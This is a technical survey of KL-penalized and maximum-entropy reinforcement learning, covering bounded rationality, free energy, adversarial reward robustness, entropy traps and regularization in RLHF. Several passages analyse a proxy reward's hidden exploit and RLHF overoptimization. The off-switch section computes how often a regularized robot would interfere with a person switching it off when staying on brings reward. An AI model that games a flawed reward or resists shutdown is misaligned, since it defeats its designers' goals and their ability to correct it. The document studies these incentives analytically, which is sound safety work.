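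Less planning time generally made movements less precise, while unequal target probabilities made them more precise towards the likely targets. Schach and colleagues measured how much each participant gained over acting without information, as a share of the largest gain possible with the information that participant used. By this measure, participants were generally close to optimal. Schach and colleagues acknowledge that most other models also predict better performance with more time, and that the base policy is hard to measure directly because people with almost no time may fail to respond at all.

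### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the KL divergence does not measure computation. If π0 is uniform over n chess moves, always playing the alphabetically first move and always playing the best move both have a divergence of log n, even though the first policy takes almost no computation and the second may take an enormous amount. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that exactly how the KL divergence relates to standard measures of computing time and memory is unknown.

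*From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* defends using the KL divergence to represent any limited resource, because a shortage of time, memory, money or effort always leaves an agent less able to reduce its uncertainty. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, accept this when only one resource varies. But the divergence depends only on the starting and final distributions, so it cannot show how an agent should balance time against memory or power. They compare the theory to Claude Shannon's limits on communication, which bound how well any code can perform without providing one. This defence works if the theory is used as a benchmark for performance, but not if it is supposed to explain how an agent thinks.

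A second objection is that the model leads back to the endless series of problems that Ortega and colleagues set out to avoid. Maximizing utility minus a KL penalty is itself a maximization problem, so solving it should also take resources. They reply that the agent never solves this problem. The agent searches at random and stops, and only an outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and information.

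The reply works as long as the agent doesn't select its own temperature. Ortega and Stocker assume that the decision-maker neither knows nor controls it. However, Ortega and colleagues say an advantage of their sampler is that the agent can adjust the difficulty of its search through the temperature. An agent that does so has to judge how much thinking a decision deserves, which is the problem the theory was meant to avoid.

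The theory also attributes random behaviour to the agent's limited capacity, whereas Todorov's and Kappen's work attributes it to passive dynamics. The same equations cover both cases, so using them to control a robot successfully is not evidence that the robot, or a person, makes decisions as the theory describes.

### Two meanings of free energy

Friston's free energy principle, which led to active inference, uses the same term for a different quantity, as Gottwald and Braun explain in their 2020 paper. This is variational free energy, which measures how poorly a trial distribution q fits a reference function φ that need not sum to 1:

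Σ q(x) log(q(x)/φ(x)).

Friston's agents minimize variational free energy, whereas bounded rational agents maximize their own form of free energy. Setting φ(x) = π0(x) exp(U(x)/λ) converts between the two, but Gottwald and Braun stress that the quantities serve different purposes. Variational free energy was developed to approximate Bayes' rule, with no utility or limit on resources.

Friston's theory is meant to explain how organisms keep quantities such as blood sugar within a healthy range. It forms φ by combining the agent's desired distribution with a model of the world, but Gottwald and Braun point out that variational inference doesn't determine how to combine them. One proposed way is a form of control as inference. In the most widely used version, φ depends on q, so the target changes as the agent fits its beliefs to it. In practice, perception and action in that version minimize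 two different quantities.

The choice between utilities and desired distributions can also change behaviour. Suppose an agent can freely pick either of two outcomes, and its desired distribution gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. An agent that matches this distribution picks the first outcome 70% of the time. A bounded rational agent with a uniform base policy and the logarithms of those probabilities as its utilities does the same at λ = 1, but it picks the first outcome 84% of the time at λ = 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as λ approaches zero.

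## Robustness to wrong rewards and wrong dynamics

In free-energy models, an agent chooses randomly because its capacity to think is limited. The same formula can also describe an agent that randomizes because its reward may be wrong. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that maximizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who sees the agent's policy and then lowers the rewards of the actions the agent favours. Later researchers worked out which errors in the reward such an agent can tolerate, and whether it can also tolerate errors in the dynamics.

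### The penalty as an adversary

The argument uses convex duality, the fact that a convex function equals the highest of the flat surfaces that lie below it. The KL divergence is convex in π, and each flat surface corresponds to one possible attack. Let Δr(a) be the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward of action a, with a negative cut meaning an increase. Suppose that the cuts must satisfy

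K = Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

To find the most that the adversary can take from a given policy π, define h(a) = π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/λ)/K, which is a probability distribution. Solving for the cut gives Δr(a) = λ log(h(a)/π0(a)) + λ log K, and averaging over π gives

Σ π(a) Δr(a) = λ KL(π||π0) − λ KL(π||h) + λ log K.

The last two terms are never positive, and both vanish when K = 1 and h = π. The worst attack is therefore

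Δr(a) = λ log(π(a)/π0(a)),

and it costs the agent exactly λ KL(π||π0). In other words,

Σ π(a) r(a) − λ KL(π||π0) = min over allowed Δr of Σ π(a) [r(a) − Δr(a)].

The KL-penalized objective equals the policy's expected reward under the worst allowed reward function, so the policy's expected reward is at least that high under every other allowed one. The adversary lowers the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the base policy π0 does and raises the others, so it cannot reduce the expected reward of an agent that follows π0.

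Ortega and Lee penalize the adversary's reward cuts exponentially instead of setting a fixed limit on them. This shifts every cut by the same constant, λ log λ, and leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. Brekelmans and colleagues derived the fixed limit, which specifies exactly which rewards the guarantee covers.

Taking logarithms of the limit shows that the soft value of the cuts must be at most zero. The adversary therefore cannot lower any reward when the temperature is near zero. A higher temperature gives it more freedom, but at any temperature it can lower one reward only by raising another.

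### Why the agent becomes indifferent

The agent's best policy in this game is the Gibbs policy, for which λ log(π(a)/π0(a)) = r(a) − λ log Z. Subtracting the worst cut from r(a) leaves λ log Z, the soft value, whatever the action. In the earlier three-action example at λ = 5, the attack looks like this:

| | Proxy reward | Adversary's cut | Reward after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
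| Second action | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Third action (the exploit) | 10 | 9.86 | 0.14 |

If one action were still better than the others after the cuts, the agent would gain by taking it more often, and the adversary would respond by cutting its reward further. The game settles only when all the actions are equally good. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

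The agent is indifferent between its actions, but it can't choose the probabilities of those actions freely. If it always took the exploit, the adversary could cut that reward by the full penalty of 34.5, leaving the agent with −24.5.

In problems with many steps, the limit applies separately in every state, with the action value Q in place of r. The worst cut for the best policy is Q(s,a) − V(s), and indifference is the path consistency equation that Nachum and colleagues used for training. The equation does not hold for policies that are not optimal, so Brekelmans and colleagues used it to check their trained policies. In their grid world, an agent earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the worst attack cut the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. At a low temperature, the adversary was weaker and the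 agent behaved almost deterministically.

### From penalties to adversaries and back

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the duality to any concave objective that depends on how often an agent visits each state and takes each action. This covers imitation of an expert and exploration without a reward, as well as soft actor-critic. They proved that the policy found with a penalty is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's worst reward. Under a technical condition that holds for soft actor-critic, this worst reward is

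r*(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

If r* is the reward, every action in state s has value V(s), so every policy is optimal. The theorem's practical use is therefore its guarantee against other rewards.

Husain and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic with a faulty reward. On a pendulum swing-up task, they added about 5 to all rewards of −5 or below, which made bad positions look better than they were. They trained on this reward and tested on the true one. In a similar test on HalfCheetah, they added about 3 to all rewards of zero or below. Some entropy gave better results than none, but results worsened when the entropy weight reached 1 on the pendulum and 2.5 on HalfCheetah. These errors only inflated rewards, so the true reward was outside the adversary's limit. The benefit is therefore evidence for using entropy, but it does not follow from the duality theorem.

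Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked in the opposite direction. They started with the errors a designer wants to guard against and derived the penalty. If the vector of reward errors in a state can have any direction but a length of at most α, the worst expected loss is

α √(Σ π(a|s)²).

With four actions and α = 1, this penalty is 0.5 for a uniform policy and 1 for a deterministic one. Spreading probability helps because the adversary has a single budget for all the actions in a state. If each action instead has its own fixed range of errors, a deterministic policy is again optimal, because spreading probability no longer forces the adversary to divide a budget among the actions.

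Derman and colleagues also recovered the KL penalty by letting the adversary cut each reward by up to λ log(π(a)/π0(a)). This limit has the same worst case as the exponential one but allows fewer reward functions, so Brekelmans and colleagues' guarantee covers more of them.

### When the dynamics are wrong

An error in the transition probabilities matters because it sends the agent to states with different values. A penalty on the policy alone doesn't include those values. Derman and colleagues conclude that policy regularization accounts for uncertainty about rewards only, and that wrong dynamics require a second penalty. If the transition errors in a state have a length of at most α', the extra penalty is

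γα' × (length of the vector of state values) × √(Σ π(a|s)²).

The two penalties make robust planning much faster, because the agent no longer has to search for the worst dynamics at every update. On a 5-by-5 grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds with the standard robust method, and the values matched. However, the convergence proof holds only for small errors. With 25 states and γ = 0.99, α' must be below about 0.002.

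Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, asked how much protection an ordinary entropy bonus gives. Write J(π; p, r) for expected reward plus entropy at a temperature of 1, under dynamics p. Their first theorem assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability. It states that J(π; p, r) equals the policy's lowest expected reward over all rewards r̃ that satisfy

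E[ Σ log Σ exp(r(s,a) − r̃(s,a)) ] ≤ ε

for some positive constant ε. The outer sum runs over the steps of an episode and the inner one over actions.

Their second theorem concerns dynamics. It assumes episodes of T steps, positive rewards and next states with finite entropy, and it uses a pessimistic reward,

r̄(s,a,s') = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s'|s,a),

where H(s'|s,a) is the entropy of the next state. The theorem states that

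J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T exp( J(π; p, r̄) )

for all altered dynamics p̃ that satisfy

E[ Σ log Σ p(s'|s,a)/p̃(s'|s,a) ] ≤ ε,

where the inner sum runs over actions and next states, and ε is some constant larger than the policy's entropy. To do well on r under altered dynamics, the agent must therefore train on r̄ instead of r. The logarithm makes it averse to risk, and the entropy term draws it to states whose outcomes already vary, which an adversary can exploit less. Computing r̄ requires a model of the dynamics, unless the noise is the same everywhere.

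Both statements need a correction because the proofs drop the constant ε when they convert the limit into a penalty. The first equality holds only at ε = 0, the limit that Eysenbach and Levine use in their appendix. The second bound should be T exp(J(π; p, r̄) − ε). For example, suppose an episode has one step and two actions, which both give a reward of 1 and lead to the same state. A uniform policy has J = 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69, but the printed bound gives J ≥ 2. In the corrected bound, each nat of policy entropy offsets one nat of allowed change in the dynamics.

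The set of allowed dynamics also excludes some simple disturbances. In Eysenbach and Levine's example, the next state is a Gaussian with variance 1. An adversary can shift its mean by β if it also doubles the variance, provided that ½β² + 5.65 ≤ ε. If it leaves the variance unchanged, the divergence is infinite. The theorem therefore does not guarantee robustness to a steady push that adds no noise, a natural disturbance for a robot.

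### Obstacles, masses and pegs

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments gave more encouraging results than the theory alone would suggest. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to a goal. After training, the researchers placed a barrier across the middle of the usual route. A policy trained with a near-zero entropy weight almost always hit the barrier. The maximum entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it. Maximum entropy training also gave better results on a button-pressing task when the researchers moved the button closer or further away.

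Adding noise to a deterministic policy does not have the same effect. In a navigation task, the agent had to pass penalized regions before reaching open space. The maximum entropy policy was precise near these regions and more random afterwards, so it could often avoid a new L-shaped obstacle. A standard policy with constant noise could also get around the obstacle, but only by straying into the penalized regions.

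The researchers then compared maximum entropy training with two methods designed for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, in which a second player disturbs the agent during training. They changed the masses of simulated walking and running robots and tested each policy over 30 episodes, with five training runs per method. With a large entropy weight, maximum entropy training was at least competitive with both methods. Giving PR-MDP and NR-MDP larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise generally didn't help, although PR-MDP with a larger network did best when the robot Hopper was much heavier.

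The hardest test was inserting a peg into a hole. For each trained policy, an optimizer searched for the shift in the hole's position that most reduced the policy's performance.

| Worst-case shift of the hole | Standard policy | Maximum entropy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Near 100% success | Near 100% success |
| 1.5 or 2 cm | Fails | Still solves the task |
| Larger | Fails | Fails |

This shows robustness to a deliberate attack, but only within a narrow range. When Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck partway through an episode, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with large displacements. Typical users of soft actor-critic may get little of this benefit, because automatic tuning usually ends with a small entropy weight and deploying only the mean action removes the variety in the policy's routes.

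The experiments used the tasks' ordinary rewards rather than the pessimistic version, and the theorem does not cover most of the changes they tested. The results therefore support the theorem less than they support the claim that learning several ways to do a task makes an agent robust.

Eysenbach and Levine's test of reward robustness is weaker because it scores policies on the objective that soft actor-critic maximizes. They evaluated policies on four simulated control tasks using the worst-case reward r − log π, and soft actor-critic did well while standard methods did badly. The average of this reward is expected reward plus entropy, which the standard methods do not maximize.

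*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the entropy bonus to the states an agent visits to improve robustness, and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses wrong rewards by reshaping the reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) examines how the entropy bonus itself can misdirect training, particularly in tasks that require precise control.

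### Entropy or divergence

One of Eysenbach and Levine's results seems to contradict their experiments. They plotted the set of rewards that a policy can tolerate at different temperatures. The set shrank as the temperature rose, so more entropy appeared to make the policy less robust. The reward the policy was trained on was also outside the set, which suggested that the policy was not robust even on that reward.

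Brekelmans and colleagues trace both oddities to the use of entropy in place of KL divergence from a uniform policy. Without a base policy, the adversary's limit is

Σ exp(Δr(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

With n actions and no cuts to the rewards, the sum is n, which is over the limit. The worst-case cut is λ log π(a), which is never positive, so this adversary only raises rewards. If there are two actions and it raises both rewards equally, it must raise each by at least λ log 2. This minimum increase is 0.69 at λ = 1 and 3.47 at λ = 5, so a higher temperature excludes more rewards.

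A uniform base policy gives each term in the sum a weight of 1/n, so leaving the rewards unchanged is always allowed, and the set of allowed rewards grows with the temperature. The entropy objective counts the constant λ log n as reward, so only inflated rewards can match the level it guarantees. The limit on dynamics in Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem has a similar flaw. Even if p̃ = p, the divergence at each step is the logarithm of the product of the number of actions and the number of states.

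Brekelmans and colleagues' correction resolves the contradiction, but a larger set of tolerable rewards is not always better for the agent, because the guaranteed reward falls as the set grows. In the three-action example, it falls from 10 at temperatures near zero to 0.11 at very high temperatures.

### Errors outside the guarantee

In that example at λ = 5, the expected proxy reward is 0.19 and the guaranteed level is 0.14. The difference, λ times the KL divergence, is a margin of about 0.05 for errors in the reward. The exploit has a probability of 0.72% and its proxy reward is 110 too high, so it inflates the expected proxy reward by about 0.79 per decision, sixteen times the margin.

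The guarantee does not apply here. The true utility lowers the exploit's reward by 110 and raises no other reward, which exceeds the adversary's limit at every temperature. At λ = 5, the adversary could lower the exploit's reward by at most 34.5, even if it could raise the other two rewards without bound.

More generally, the limit allows a reward only if the base policy's average reward under it is at least as high as under the proxy. In the example, the base policy earns 0.11 by the proxy but −0.001 in true utility, so the limit excludes the true utility. The true reward always fails this test if the proxy overrates actions that the base policy sometimes takes and underrates none. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a proxy with a hidden exploit unless the proxy underrates something else by enough to compensate.

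The guarantee extends to any reward if we accept a lower guaranteed level. If the cuts give a sum K greater than 1, subtracting λ log K from each cut brings the sum back to 1. The policy's expected true utility is then at least the original level minus λ log K. For the exploit, K is about 3.6 million and the guaranteed level is −75, while the policy's actual expected utility is −0.60. The bound is correct but far too loose to be useful, and heavy-tailed reward errors can make K infinite.

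Designers who can list the rewards they are worried about have a better option, which is to train on a single reward whose tolerated set includes every reward on the list. Eysenbach and Levine show how to construct this reward and tested the method on ten problems, each with five actions and five candidate rewards. On average, the resulting policies achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a uniform policy and 56% for a policy that was optimal for the lowest candidate reward of each action. The method protects only against rewards on the list, so it can miss an exploit that nobody anticipated.

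## How a uniform base policy differs from a trusted one

A guarantee that measures a policy against its base is only as good as the base. In the example of a rare exploit among three actions, the base policy took the exploit once in a thousand decisions. If the designers have no such policy, they may use a uniform one instead. At λ = 5 the exponential factors are still 1, 1.221 and 7.389, but they now have equal weight, so the exploit's probability is

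7.389 / (1 + 1.221 + 7.389) = 77%.

| λ | Exploit, trusted base | Exploit, uniform base |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (base policy) | 0.1% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 77% |
| 2 | 12% | 98% |
| 1 | 95% | 99.98% |

At λ = 5, the expected true utility is −76.8 with the uniform base and −0.60 with the trusted one. With the uniform base, a higher temperature can't bring the exploit's probability below a third, because the uniform policy itself takes the exploit a third of the time. Randomness therefore protects the designers only if the base policy already makes bad actions rare.

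Switching to a uniform base in effect removes the penalty of −λ log π0(a) that the trusted base puts on each action. At λ = 5, this raises the exploit's effective reward by 34.5 and the first action's by only 0.5.

A uniform base can still work well if bad actions are a tiny share of the list. Suppose the designers list 1,000 actions, of which 900 are versions of the first action, 99 are versions of the second and one is the exploit. A uniform policy over this list behaves exactly like the trusted base.

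### Listing the same action twice

With an entropy bonus, m identical copies of an action count as one action with a reward of r + λ log m. At λ = 5, listing the exploit twice raises its total probability from 77% to 87%, even though the second copy does nothing new. With a KL penalty, the designers can split the exploit's original base probability of 0.1% equally between the two copies, and its total probability stays at 0.7%. If they instead reset the base to uniform over the longer list, duplicating the exploit raises its total probability again.

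Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. Maximizing action entropy sends the agent to that state two-thirds of the time. They propose maximizing the entropy of the next state instead, which sends the agent to each of the two possible states half the time. When each action has a certain outcome, their bonus for an action is −log of the total probability of all actions with the same outcome. The agent can estimate this without a full model of the world by learning to guess which actions could have caused an observed move. One of their tests is a four-room grid with the goal at the top left and several copies of the action "Right", so a bonus for action entropy pushes the agent away from the goal.

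The entropy of continuous actions depends on the unit of measurement. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, argue that measuring a robot's acceleration in feet per minute squared instead of metres per second squared should not change its best policy. This change of units multiplies every acceleration value by 11,811, which adds log 11,811 ≈ 9.4 nats of entropy per motor. The added constant makes no difference in a single decision, but an agent that controls how long it runs gains an extra 9.4λ per motor for every step.

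Units also affect soft actor-critic, whose usual target is an entropy of −1 nat per motor. If a motor's actions range from −0.005 to 0.005, its highest possible entropy is log 0.01 = −4.6 nats. The policy cannot reach the target, so the temperature rises without limit. A KL divergence avoids this problem because a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

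### What agents value when every reward is zero

Setting every reward to zero isolates the effect of the penalty. With a normalized base policy, the soft value satisfies

V(s) = λ log Σ π0(a|s) exp(γ E[V(s')]/λ),

where E averages over next states. If V is zero everywhere, the right-hand side is λ log 1 = 0, so the equation holds, and it has only one solution. Every state is worth zero and the agent simply follows its base policy.

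An entropy bonus removes π0 from the equation. Brekelmans and colleagues describe it as a KL penalty with a base that gives every action a weight of 1, so the weights sum to the number of actions. If every state has n actions and the run never ends, each state is worth λ log n/(1 − γ), or 139λ for four actions at γ = 0.99, while a terminal state is worth zero. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, V(s) is λ times the logarithm of the number of action sequences still available, so the agent prefers states with more choices ahead of them.

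Mohammadpour and colleagues illustrate this with two routes to the end of a run. One is direct, and the other passes through an extra state with n actions that all do the same thing. The rewards on the two routes are equal, but the entropy bonus in the extra state is worth λ log n, so the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1), or 10% when n is 9. With a KL penalty and a uniform base policy, the probability is 50% for any n. Their own remedy is to divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of its number of actions. The probability of taking the direct route is then one-third for every n above 1, so the agent still favours the route with the extra state.

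Another experiment used soft Q-learning on a grid where each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the far corner. At λ = 0.4, the time to reach it became very large in grids with more than six dimensions. Each dimension adds two actions, so a random step in six dimensions earns an entropy bonus of 0.4 log 12 = 0.99, just under the penalty. In seven dimensions the bonus is 0.4 log 14 = 1.06, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent does better by wandering forever than by reaching the corner.

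Yu and colleagues found the same problem in soft actor-critic. In a chain of five positions, each step had a reward of −0.05 and the run ended at the last position. With the entropy weight fixed at 0.2, random movement added about 0.14 of entropy reward per step, and the agent hardly ever finished. A simulated two-legged robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, which prolonged the episode and collected more entropy reward. Removing the terminal state from the chain eliminated the effect, and subtracting the running average of the entropy reward reduced it. They note that the bias reverses if the entropy is negative, as it can be when the range of actions is narrow. Changing the units of the actions can therefore make an agent seek the end of an episode instead of avoiding it.

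### Behaviour from entropy alone

Some researchers think this preference for open options may be a basis for intelligent behaviour. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, simulated objects under a force that points towards states with more varied futures. The force is a temperature times the slope of the path entropy, the entropy of the distribution over all paths the system could follow within a fixed time. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, freeing a third disc inside. Two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together, bringing an object within reach.

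Kappen (2013) objects in a short reply, *Comment*, that the theory does not explain these results. In discrete time, each step adds the entropy of the noise to the path entropy. If the noise is the same everywhere, the total is the same from every starting point and the force is zero. In continuous time, the path entropy diverges. A relative entropy would stay finite, but it depends on base dynamics that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. Kappen accepts that there would be a force if walls ended a path on contact, but the walls in these simulations were elastic. Hidden variables might explain the tool and string puzzles, but not the particle or the pole.

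The maximum occupancy principle avoids this objection because its agents have different numbers of actions in different states and can die. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that animals maximize the discounted entropy of their future actions and states, and value food only because it lets them keep moving. A dead agent has only one option forever, so death has zero value and the agent avoids it without any reward for survival.

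In one test, an agent lost energy at every step and could eat in any of four rooms. It explored all four but headed almost straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, even though the researchers added enough random actions to match the two agents' lifespans. A random walker starved early. In another test, a simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. A four-legged robot trained by soft actor-critic with zero reward learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump.

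*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* attributes the apparent goals of such agents to the long-term part of the objective, which restrains the pursuit of entropy at each step. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the principle to agents that can't see whether food is available. On a small grid with two food sources, their agent travelled between them 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for an active inference agent with a similar lifespan and similarly random actions.

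All these behaviours depend on using entropy without a normalized base. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent with no reward and a KL penalty with a uniform base follows a random walk, even next to a fatal state. They call such a penalty self-defeating for their purposes.

### An agent with an off switch

For an agent that people may need to switch off, the lack of a survival motive is an advantage. Suppose a robot has four actions, one of which switches it off for good, and every reward is zero. With an entropy bonus and γ = 0.99, the value of staying on satisfies

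V/λ = log(1 + 3 exp(0.99 V/λ)),

which gives V = 110λ. The robot switches itself off with a probability of exp(−110) per step, or less than one in 10^47. The temperature cancels, so lowering it does not help while rewards are zero. With a KL penalty and a uniform base, the robot switches itself off 25% of the time.

In practice, a person would usually operate the switch, and the robot would choose whether to interfere. If a trusted base policy interferes once in a thousand times and staying on brings no extra reward, the KL-regularized robot interferes equally often. But the penalty doesn't remove the incentive to stay on and collect reward. If staying on brings 10 more units of future reward, the robot interferes 96% of the time at λ = 1. A base policy that never interferes would prevent this, because the Gibbs policy gives zero probability to any action the base policy never takes.

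### Entropy traps

An entropy bonus can also attract an agent to states where its actions no longer matter. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with actions between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative action leads to a good state and any other action to a hopeless one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the hopeless state, every action earns −1.

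At λ = 1, the soft values are

V(good) = log(0.2 e^1 + 1.8 e^−20) = −0.61

V(hopeless) = log(2 e^−1) = −0.31.

After discounting by 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304, so the agent prefers the hopeless state. It would succeed almost every time in the good state, but only with precise actions, whose entropy is log 0.2 = −1.61. Acting freely in the hopeless state has entropy log 2 = 0.69. The entropy difference of 2.30 outweighs the reward difference of 2.

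The exact Gibbs policy chooses the hopeless state 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse, because its Gaussian policy converged on the wrong half of the range and almost every run ended there. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, chose the good state.

Normalizing the uniform base does not remove this trap, because it subtracts log 2 from both soft values and leaves their order unchanged. That order depends on how much probability the base gives to the narrow band of successful actions. The good state has the higher value if this probability is above e^−2, or 13.5%, but a uniform base gives the band only 10%. Using a trusted policy that succeeds 90% of the time as the base would raise the good state's value to 0.89, compared with −1 for the hopeless one. Lowering the temperature below about 0.87 also removes the trap, but Zhang and colleagues show that changing the hopeless state's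 reward can restore it at any positive temperature.

Their main theorem extends the construction to any decision problem with continuous actions. Between a chosen state and each of its next states, they insert an extra state in which one range of actions continues the run as before and another ends it. The sizes of the two ranges and the final reward determine the extra state's soft value, so they can steer the maximum entropy policy at the chosen state without changing the ordinary best policy. If they do this at every state, the policy that is best under the entropy bonus can earn as little as the worst policy in the original problem.

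The proof requires different actions to lead to different next states, because if two actions lead to the same state, changing what happens afterwards affects both equally. The theorem is compatible with Geist and colleagues' limit on how much a penalty can reduce reward, because that limit depends on the range of the penalty, and the entropy of continuous actions has no lower bound. The theorem shows that traps are possible, but not how common they are in real tasks.

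### Quadrotors, vehicles and hoppers

Zhang and colleagues then compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six control tasks, with five training runs each. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic learned quickly on a simplified quadrotor with only thrust and pitch to control. It always failed when it had to control the four rotors separately, while PPO succeeded.

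To find out why, the researchers trained a second value network on the same data without the entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft values were higher for steering further away. The plain values had a narrow peak at the correct action, which was to brake and steer back, as PPO did. The researchers then modified soft actor-critic to use the plain values wherever the two networks' outputs differed greatly, which largely corrected its behaviour on both the vehicle and the quadrotor. This is better evidence against the entropy term than the comparison with PPO, which differs from soft actor-critic in many other ways. Automatic temperature tuning improved soft actor-critic on some of the difficult tasks, but not enough to beat PPO.

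On the other three tasks, the entropy bonus helped. In one, the goal lay behind a wall, and the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal. PPO moved towards the wall and stopped exploring before it found a way around, while soft actor-critic went around it. PPO also became too deterministic too early when balancing a two-link arm. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the soft values were higher for leaning forward, although the plain values at that stage of training were higher for steadier poses. The robot could recover from this risky lean and went on to learn a better way of hopping. On the vehicle and the quadrotor, a similar departure from the action with the highest plain value often led to states from which the agent could not recover.

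## Entropy bonuses and reference policies in language-model training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of many thousands. Almost every random sequence of tokens is gibberish, so a uniform base policy is a much worse default for a language model than for a robot. Developers have still tried entropy bonuses, as well as KL penalties towards a trusted model, and since 2025 many have trained reasoning models with neither.

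### A charge or a payment for each token

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers. The base policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this last stage, known as the reference model. For each token yₜ, the trainer compares the two models' probabilities and subtracts

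λ [ log π(yₜ | earlier text) − log π0(yₜ | earlier text) ]

from the reward. Averaged over the model's own answers, these charges add up to λ times the KL divergence. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer, while the KL charge applies at every token.

An entropy bonus adds −λ log π(yₜ | earlier text) to the reward and does not use the reference policy. Suppose the trained model gives a nonsense token a probability of 1%, the reference gives it one in a million, and λ is 0.05. If the model writes that token, a KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × log 10,000 = 0.46 from the reward, while an entropy bonus adds 0.05 × log 100 = 0.23.

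Developers use the KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers. He calls the penalty the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026. The entropy bonus, by contrast, is meant to keep the model trying varied answers so that it can discover better ones.

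Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence instead of a fixed KL weight. A controller raised the weight λ by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Trainers later went back to a small constant weight, or to none.

### Pythia with and without a reference

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the reference model. SimPO, a successful method that trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, needs no reference model. They showed that SimPO's objective follows from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, apart from two practical adjustments for answer length and for the margin between preferred and rejected answers. The same objective might therefore work when a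 model is trained on new answers it generates itself.

The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results against reference summaries. The KL-penalized runs used λ = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The researchers tried six weights for the entropy bonus, from 0.01 to 0.5.

| Model size | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
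|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Performed well | Stable at 10⁻⁷ and better than the starting model |
| 2.8 billion | Stable and effective | Every run overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, and none beat the starting model |
| 6.9 billion | Stable | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

With an entropy bonus weight of 10⁻⁶, the runs quickly overoptimized at every model size. The smallest model succeeded at 10⁻⁷, but not because of the bonus, since it did about as well with a weight of zero. The entropy bonus shrank during training in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimized ones.

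Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens when a model drifts from the reference. The KL penalty grows and pulls the model back. The entropy bonus also grows as the model's text becomes less probable, but it increases the reward, so nothing pulls the model back. Limiting each update more tightly did not help. Even with a clipping range of 10⁻⁴ instead of the usual 0.2, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's updates kept getting larger until it overoptimized.

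They also reversed the sign of the bonus to penalize entropy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this kept the smallest model stable at weights of 0.05 and 0.1, but no weight produced stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The result is consistent with the idea that entropy bonuses encourage overoptimization, but it is not conclusive. A penalty weight of 0.01 was too weak to stabilize the smallest model, so training at that learning rate might well have failed even without an entropy term.

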